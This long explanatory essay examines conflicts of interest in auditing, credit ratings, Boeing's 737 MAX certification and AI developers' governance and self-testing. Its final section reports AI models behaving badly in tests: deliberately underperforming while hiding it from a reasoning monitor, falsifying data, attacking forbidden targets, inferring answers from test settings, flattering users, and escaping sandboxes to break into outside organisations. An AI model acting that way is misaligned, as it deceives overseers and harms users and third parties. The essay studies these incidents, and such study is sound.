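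| A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Managers could replace an auditor who disagreed with them | The company still pays, and the directors still work for it |
| A new public body inspects auditors | The profession mostly reviewed itself | Inspectors see only a sample of audits, after the auditor has signed |

Of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, the audit committee is probably the most important for day-to-day disputes. At a company like Enron, a chief financial officer who disliked an auditor's questions could threaten to hire another firm. Under the Act, he has to persuade directors who don't report to him. This helps less when the directors, like a university's trustees, also want the organisation to look good.

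The evidence for banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit is weaker than the Enron scandal suggests. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies which bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, a possible sign that managers had adjusted the figures. But in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors with larger consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a financially troubled company might not survive. Such a warning is hard to give a client, so willingness to give it is a fairly good test of independence.

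Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, examined companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees auditors received for designing accounting systems or for internal audit, two services Congress had banned auditors from selling to companies they audit. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Higher fees for unspecified other services were associated with more corrections.

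All three studies compare companies that chose how much consulting to buy, so they cannot easily separate the effect of the fees from the effects of other differences between the companies. A large company with complicated accounts may need more advice and also make more mistakes. The studies also measure average effects, so a ban may still be worthwhile if it prevents a few very large failures. A ban also makes auditors look more independent to investors.

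### The inspector of auditors

The new inspector is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. The audit firms do not choose it and cannot switch to another inspector.

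The board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors also concentrate on difficult audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these figures are high for a profession that had already been inspected for about 20 years, and investors would not have learned about the deficiencies from the audit reports, which are almost always favourable.

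Inspection gives audit firms a new reason to cheat. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired former employees of the board that inspects audits and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the work on some of them. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle a case over this and over cheating in internal training exams. An inspector can only learn how a firm normally works if the firm doesn't know which audits will be chosen.

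The board also depends on politicians. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that part because it did not fit the special procedure for budget bills. The board's chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC has since replaced most of the other members and approved a smaller budget for 2026. Moving inspections to the SEC would not necessarily weaken them, but an inspector whose leaders can lose their jobs after an election is not fully independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body to oversee the auditors of AI companies, and that body could face the same pressure.

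### What Wirecard shows about reform

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main stock index. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade.

Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to Wirecard, but the European Union's own reforms took effect in 2016. They banned auditors from doing many kinds of consulting for audit clients, limited fees for the rest, and generally required large companies to change audit firms after ten years. EY approved three more sets of Wirecard's accounts under these rules.

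The Financial Times, which had published doubts about Wirecard for years, reported that the company's auditor, EY, did not ask a Singapore bank directly from 2016 to 2018 whether it held large sums for Wirecard. EY relied instead on documents from Wirecard and an outside trustee. Confirming a bank balance with the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts after learning that documents about the balances were false. It has said the fraud was elaborate and meant to deceive auditors. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as listed firms and banks.

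It is hard to say how much the conflict of interest contributed to this. EY's auditors may have trusted a client they had known for years, or done poor work, and a government examiner could have made the same mistake. Germany's financial regulator did little better. In 2019 it temporarily banned investors from betting on a fall in Wirecard's share price and filed a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists. But the case shows that limiting auditors' consulting work doesn't ensure that they get their evidence from someone other than the client.

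### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Almost every company pays its auditor, so audits are a poor way to measure the effect of client payment. Credit ratings give a better comparison. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The agencies at first charged investors for ratings, but investors could easily pass them on to others who had not paid. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

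Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improvement in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

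S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise lowered the interest that issuers paid by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for the average issue. Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain, because the issuer either probably paid a higher fee or had more reason to want a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the conflict of interest caused the increase.

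*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change differently. It finds that after agencies began to charge issuers, they predicted defaults more accurately and sooner than agencies that charged investors. Issuers may have shared more information with an agency they had hired, and some of the higher ratings may have been right. Investors accepted lower interest on the bonds, but they would have done so whether the new ratings were informative or misleading.

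Both findings could be true. An agency with better information can rank bonds more accurately and still be too generous to its best customers. Ratings rose only where S&P had more to gain, which is still good evidence of bias unless those were also the bonds it learned most about. Neither study shows that charging investors avoids conflicts, and an investor who already owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested another alternative by changing who chose and paid pollution auditors.

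### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out the argument that rating agencies depend so much on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth risking it. The paper adds that several studies have nevertheless found that who pays affects the ratings. The same argument about confidence applies to auditors, whom investors can also sue.

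There is some good evidence that an auditor's reputation matters. In 2002 it emerged that ComROAD, a German technology company audited by KPMG, had invented most of its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that the share prices of KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3% around the main news of the scandal, and that more clients than usual later left KPMG. German law made it hard for investors to win much money from auditors, so fear of lawsuits probably does not explain this.

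Andersen is the harder case for the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to risk losing Enron rather than its reputation. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit had much more to lose than the average partner if Enron left, and he and his team made most of the decisions. Clients left Andersen once the scandal broke, and the firm had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. The risk of collapse had not prevented the bad audits.

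Andersen's collapse may also have made later threats less believable, because it left only four firms able to audit the largest companies. In 2005 US prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of pursuing a trial that could have reduced the number to three. A client that wants to punish one of the four by leaving has few places to go, especially if another of them already sells it consulting services.

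Liability can also come late. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their highest grade to many mortgage investments that later failed. In 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states that it had inflated its ratings. It did not admit breaking the law, and its employees had already collected their pay for the years in question.

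## Can a company separate its checkers from its builders?

Auditors and rating agencies are at least separate from the firms they judge. A company that checks its own product must use its own employees, but it can keep the checkers apart from the people who build and sell it. How much this helps depends on how much power the builders' managers still have over the checkers.

### The usual design

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk among three groups, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, calls the three lines. The first is the operating teams, who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is a risk function, which supports and challenges those teams. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in the work of the other two, checks whether that work is effective, and reports to the board.

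*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains why a board needs both a risk officer and an auditor. The risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the auditor tells them how far to trust the risk officer, whose method for estimating the risks may be flawed, for example. Most directors work part-time, and without these two roles they would depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

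At an AI developer, the operating teams would train the model. The risk function would decide which dangerous abilities to test for and would question the results. Internal audit would check that the tests were sensible, that the company ran the ones it had promised, and that the board heard about the bad results as well as the good ones.

A company can draw this chart without giving its checkers any real freedom. Suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that a new model can help criminals break into hospital computers. Four conditions determine whether her finding will matter:

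- **Who hires, pays and dismisses her.** If the head of product sets her bonus, she has a reason to look for an innocent explanation.
- **Whom she reports to.** If her report goes only to the executive who built the model, the board may never hear of it.
- **Whether she can stop the release.** If she can only advise, the launch can go ahead over her objection.
- **Whether she can speak outside.** If the company ignores her, she needs to be able to tell a regulator without losing her job or her shares.

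The conditions depend on one another. A tester with a veto will rarely use it if the head of product can dismiss her. No company can fully meet the condition about pay, because all its employees' salaries come from the same revenue. But a company can let its board decide the pay and dismissal of the head of internal audit, so that no executive can punish that person for an unwelcome report.

### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

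Boeing is a good test of internal separation because some of its checkers had a formal duty to the government. An American-made airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work for more than 50 years.

The FAA used to appoint the company engineers who checked designs on its behalf one by one, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a system, fully in place by 2009, under which it authorises a company to appoint and manage the engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

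The process works roughly like this:

1. Boeing proposes how it will show that each part of a design meets the safety rules.
2. The FAA decides which parts to check itself and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
4. For the delegated parts, a representative decides on the FAA's behalf whether the evidence is good enough.
5. The FAA reviews some of this work, concentrating on the greater risks, and issues the certificate.

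The FAA was supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. For the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### Why the FAA delegated so much

The FAA had too few people to do the work. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and only six of them were senior. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft much better than anyone at the agency, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

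Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines made roughly 90 million flights, and only one passenger died in an accident. Supporters of delegation could cite this record, but it is weak evidence about the new system's effect because flying had been getting safer since long before 2005. The count also covers only US airlines, so it excludes the first 737 MAX crash, which involved an Indonesian airline.

The FAA's staff shortage was a weaker argument for delegating work to a company, because few people would then be available to oversee it. The agency had about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the job. In 2015, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a thorough way to work out how many overseers it needed, and that the problems its overseers found were often paperwork errors.

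### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a new flight-control system called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for reviewing MCAS's safety documents, but later delegated it to Boeing.

In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with MCAS, one of Boeing's representatives questioned whether it could activate repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and nobody told the FAA about the concern. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". They did not report this either, because no rule required them to.

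Some of the checkers had noticed the danger and raised it inside the company. Their concerns did not leave the company, partly because Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists, an arrangement meant to keep the agency from receiving too many questions. An international review commissioned by the FAA thought the agency's staff would probably have recognised the problem if they had known the details of MCAS, though that is easier to say in hindsight. The House committee also describes cases in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts, so telling the agency might not have been enough.

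Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsh. But the international review made similar criticisms of the FAA's staffing and of how much it had delegated. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation judged the certification system more favourably and did not recommend ending delegation.

The best evidence on how the representatives felt is a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016 and a whistleblower later gave to Congress. Of the representatives who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Elsewhere the House report says the 39% experienced undue pressure, and DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the investigation, left out the word "potential" in a letter to colleagues. The milder wording is probably closer to what people told Boeing. The 29% may matter more, since a company will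 not learn about pressure that its staff are afraid to report. Two executives who had run the 737 MAX programme told investigators that they knew about the survey but denied that undue pressure was a significant issue.

A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the older one gave him more reason to be strict. Engineers then knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought the newer system had removed that check. He may have overstated the threat, because the FAA rarely dismissed anyone and in one case took more than three years to remove an engineer whose work it doubted.

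Going to the board did not work either. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, warned his superiors in the summer of 2018 that exhausted workers and a rushed schedule were putting safety at risk. He wanted Boeing to pause production, but the company did not slow it. After the first crash Pierson, by then retired, wrote to every member of the board. He says none replied. The second aircraft crashed less than three weeks after his letter. Boeing's chief executive testified that the company had looked into the concerns and answered them, which Pierson disputes. There is no evidence that the factory's problems caused either crash, but the directors could not have known that when they received the letter.

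### What changed after 2020

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the representatives a company selects, and the company may not stop them from talking to the agency. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. Boeing had badly misjudged those reactions for MCAS.

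These changes make it easier for representatives to speak to the regulator, but Boeing still selects and pays them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and given managers fewer chances to retaliate, though they could still do so through pay and layoff rankings.

The FAA still delegates checks to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authority to carry them out until 2028. The agency has been more cautious about the final check on each finished aircraft. It took over that check from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and began sharing it again in September 2025, with the FAA and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks. However, the FAA's own checks did not guarantee safety. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not refitted its bolts, and the FAA had issued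 that aircraft's certificate itself.

### Committees, boards and a trust at AI developers

Safety staff at AI developers lack even the formal duty to a regulator that Boeing's representatives had. Schuett found no sign in public information that the leading developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. The developers had designed their own arrangements, which they describe in their safety frameworks.

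| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 |
| Who advises on thresholds and safeguards | Internal teams, with some outside experts | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Internal safety teams |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a deputy | Internal councils |
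| Who can overrule them | The board, part of which a trust elects | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Not stated |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the table shows how the company divided the roles before then.

None of the three arrangements did well on pay and dismissal. The advisers were employees, many of whom own shares in their company or its parent, and OpenAI's leadership chose the members of its advisory group. Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Someone in that position understands the models very well and is hard for a product manager to intimidate, but Kaplan was helping to build what he was judging and had a founder's stake in its success.

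Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to independence. Its trustees hold no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic has said they will eventually choose a majority. The trust cannot itself block a model's release, so it depends on directors who are willing to confront the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the officer had to inform the board and the trust before a release. This gave both a chance to object, but the policy did not require their approval.

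OpenAI gave its board's safety committee the clearest power to stop a release. Since 2024, the committee has been able to delay a launch until the company addresses the committee's safety concerns. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that preserved this power. OpenAI also agreed that its directors would set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. It is hard to tell how much the power matters in practice, because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its proceedings were confidential and would not say whether it had ever halted a release.

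A board may also be unable to use its powers. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Schuett cites the episode as a warning about boards that lack reliable information, though he doubts that anyone can say whether an internal audit team would have changed the outcome. The employees may have been protecting their own finances, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and would have lost a great deal of money if the deal had collapsed. They may also have thought the board was wrong.

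Google DeepMind's arrangement is the hardest to judge from its framework, which left the review of a dangerous model to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave councils inside DeepMind and Google as examples. Council members may disagree with the team that built the model, but they work for the same company and answer to the same chief executives.

### Can staff take a concern outside?

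In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released former employees from it. Later that year it published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline that staff can use anonymously. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic also set up an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

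A California law, SB 53, has required some of this since January 2026. Large AI developers must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, update them every month on the company's response, and pass the reports to directors and senior officers at least every three months. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees if they report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Boeing's representatives could not rely on this much protection in 2016. But the law protects only staff who work on managing such risks, so it may not cover an engineer on the product team who notices a problem. It also does not protect staff who tell journalists or an outside evaluator.

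### Should AI developers have internal auditors?

Schuett proposes that AI developers create an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The team could ask why the company had tested for some dangerous abilities and not others, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. It could also hire outsiders to try to break into the company's systems. Employees could bring concerns to the auditors, who have the access to investigate and could report to the directors. That would not guarantee that the directors act. When Pierson wrote to Boeing's board, the company already had to have an internal audit function because it was listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

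The auditors could also check whether the company keeps its own promises. The leading developers' frameworks all once included a commitment to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. Because a pause would be so expensive, the people involved have a strong reason to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether they reached that conclusion too easily. But an internal auditor can only hold a company to promises it still makes, and Anthropic dropped its pledge when it rewrote its framework in 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

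Schuett admits three weaknesses in internal audit. Audits would annoy busy researchers and might delay a launch by weeks or months. Few people know both auditing and AI, so developers would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing. And senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. This last weakness is the most serious, because the audit team exists to provide an independent check. Research in other industries links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

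*Frontier AI Auditing* argues instead for independent auditors. It holds that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the results in other industries. The auditors would examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave, and they would have access to governance records and could interview staff. Schuett would have an internal team examine many of the same things. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they too have an interest in who does the auditing.

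The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different readers. An internal auditor tells directors what executives may have left out. Outsiders get little from internal audits because they rarely see the results. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note that this lack of access is partly why the public and other outsiders do not regard such audits as credible or independent. Schuett agrees that developers should not assess their own work, and treats outside auditors as a necessary complement. But an internal team is there every day, while an outside auditor may arrive after the important choices have been made.

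It is less clear whether the law requires internal audit. Verma and colleagues write in one place that the European Union's AI Act requires it and in another that it is only recommended. Schuett says the act contains no rules on it, which seems right. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does ask companies to make somebody responsible for internal assurance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that an audit team would help them meet the code. It also considers whether to staff the team from inside the company, which would keep secrets safer, or from outside, which would make the auditors more independent.

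A developer that wanted its checking team to have real independence could let the board appoint, pay and dismiss the team's head, and require the directors to hear from her before they allow a risky release. It could also give her unedited reports to any outside auditor it hires, who could then see which warnings the company had received and what it did about them.

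## What has come of AI developers testing their own models?

Leading AI developers usually test a major new model for dangerous abilities before they sell it. They have sometimes delayed or shelved a profitable launch because of what they found. But OpenAI released an update that some of its own testers had doubts about, and in 2026 models under test broke into other organisations' computers.

### The case for self-evaluation

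A developer can test its model before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, described tests run over the previous few days on Astra, a model that was released almost four weeks later. OpenAI had concluded the night before publication that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. An evaluator who gets the model just before launch cannot warn anyone that early, and a model can do damage while it is still in the laboratory.

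Developers can also test their models more thoroughly than outsiders can. OpenAI's staff searched for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) while reading the company's internal safeguard rules and Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one part of this search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had only four working days with Astra before release. But OpenAI decided how long SecureBio would get, so the difference is a better argument for giving outsiders more time than for leaving the tests to developers.

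Developers can fix the faults they find in their own models, unlike outsiders, who can only report them. OpenAI, for example, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write attacks on software, and added protections against those jailbreaks.

The last argument is that the developer should bear the burden of proof. It wants to sell the model, so it seems fair that it should pay to show that the model is safe enough. If outsiders had to prove that a model was dangerous, an untested model would go on sale. Drug companies carry the same burden, but the FDA decides whether they have met it. The argument is therefore a good reason to make developers test their models, but it doesn't justify giving them the final say on the results.

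### GPT-6 Astra, from threshold to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical for cybersecurity and decides whether a model meets it. A model meets it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

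OpenAI first gave Astra a public test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another that it had memorised. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

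OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a real browser to attack and let it work alone. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. A team that wanted a low score could have discounted the result and stopped testing. OpenAI instead asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

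On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. The company still had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership approved the launch. OpenAI began the release on 3 September and published the system card the same day, including results from several outside evaluators.

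| OpenAI's judgement | Outside check in the card | What the outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | Irregular, a security company | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34, but Astra did not break into any fully hardened target |
| High but not Critical in biology | SecureBio | Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest SecureBio had seen |
| Below High at improving AI itself | None | – |
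| Safeguards resist jailbreaks | Four private companies | They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Better behaved than Sol | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluator | Astra attacked forbidden targets in some of AISI's simulations, and Apollo thought its own results were weak evidence |
| Harder to monitor than Sol | AISI | Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring |
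| Safe enough to release | None | – |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's own finding was more alarming than the outside testers'. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a level it defines by what a model can do against well-protected targets, while the outside tester Irregular saw no success against the best-protected ones. OpenAI's experts had used a very high reasoning setting and let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once, which may explain the difference. Readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI for the Critical rating, but it is easier to believe because it went against the company's interests.

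The virology score is one of the few numbers that readers can compare directly. OpenAI ran a set of SecureBio's virology questions itself and reported 55.8%, close to SecureBio's result, although the two treated refusals differently. The judgement that Astra was below Critical in biology rests on four other tests, three of them new. OpenAI admitted that setting pass marks for the new tests was difficult, and it chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell well short of the pass mark on some of the four tests and came closer on one, where it scored 0.53 against 0.60.

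OpenAI replaced two of its tests just before launching Astra, which invites suspicion. It says it had begun replacing them before it tested Astra. It had a good reason to drop one of them, because some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI also published Astra's scores on both old tests, and they were far below the old pass marks, so the change did not alter the verdict.

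Outside testers mattered most in testing whether Astra stays within its instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a nearby decoy system. Sol attacked the decoy in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. AISI's test was a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

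Astra looked much safer than Sol in the test OpenAI chose, but more dangerous in the one AISI later chose. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of AISI's runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Part of the gap may reflect skill, since a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail. Both tests were artificial, and Astra often suspected this in AISI's, so neither establishes how it would behave in a real company's network.

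In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo warned that Astra's low rate was not substantial evidence either way, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra so often remarked that it was being tested.

OpenAI volunteered evidence that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The company told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. AISI agreed that Astra had become better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, but did not have time to test whether the model could escape monitoring in longer tasks.

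About a day before OpenAI announced the rollout, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as The Stack reported. OpenAI justified the release partly on the grounds that Astra had respected restrictions better than Sol in the company's own tests. AISI's later comparison cast doubt on that argument.

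OpenAI has since corrected the card. On 9 September it added a warning that a model with no failures in these tests might still fail elsewhere. On 22 September it changed Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. A dated log at the top lists the changes, which is good practice, though many people will have read only the first version.

Outsiders also checked a result that OpenAI was keen to advertise. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, told The Next Web in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* that Astra had effectively matched humans on the games. The foundation's own figures were 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on one with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Both scores are real, but only the first can be compared like for like with other companies' models.

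### Findings that cost the developer money

Because of the Critical designation, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. It also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These steps suggest that OpenAI does not always bend its findings towards a quick launch.

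There are some reasons for caution. The designation also advertises how powerful Astra is, particularly to companies that want to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI began the release only 27 days after its first warning. By then the danger was hard to deny, so any bias would more likely have affected the company's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient, which no outsider had to approve. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, and might have been less careful without it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a break-in by OpenAI's own agents as one reason for strengthening its safeguards, along with the early findings about Astra.

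The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, may be a stronger example. OpenAI shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Shelving a release is a bigger sacrifice than delaying it by a few weeks, although OpenAI could still sell the existing Astra model. The news came out through the press, and outsiders cannot see how badly the new model did or whether the existing one would have passed the same tests.

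### A launch that testers had doubts about

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Its standard tests had looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impression, and later called this the wrong decision.

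Much of this was error. OpenAI had not built the right test, and "slightly off" is a hard complaint to act on. But the company's commercial interest probably mattered too. OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that users liked the model, which is also what brings in money, and users tend to like flattery even though it is a fault. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Nobody had to hide a bad result, because the company was already measuring success in a way that suited it. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over this kind of concern even when the numbers look good.

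### Tests that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an evaluation non-profit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

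The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's security team noticed it, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it also noticed suspicious activity, but it did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Poor containment seems to have been the main cause of the attack. OpenAI was running the test without the safeguards it gives its customers, which is reasonable when the aim is to see everything a model can do, but makes the sandbox much more important. A conflict of interest may have contributed, because OpenAI would have had to pay for a stronger sandbox, while Hugging Face bore much of the harm from a weak one. Nobody has shown that OpenAI saved money or time for that reason. OpenAI believes its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack, but it bases this on tests it ran itself afterwards.

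OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the tests should have run offline, but a contractor had accidentally given the models internet access. The models took data from one organisation and planted malicious software in another case. The software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

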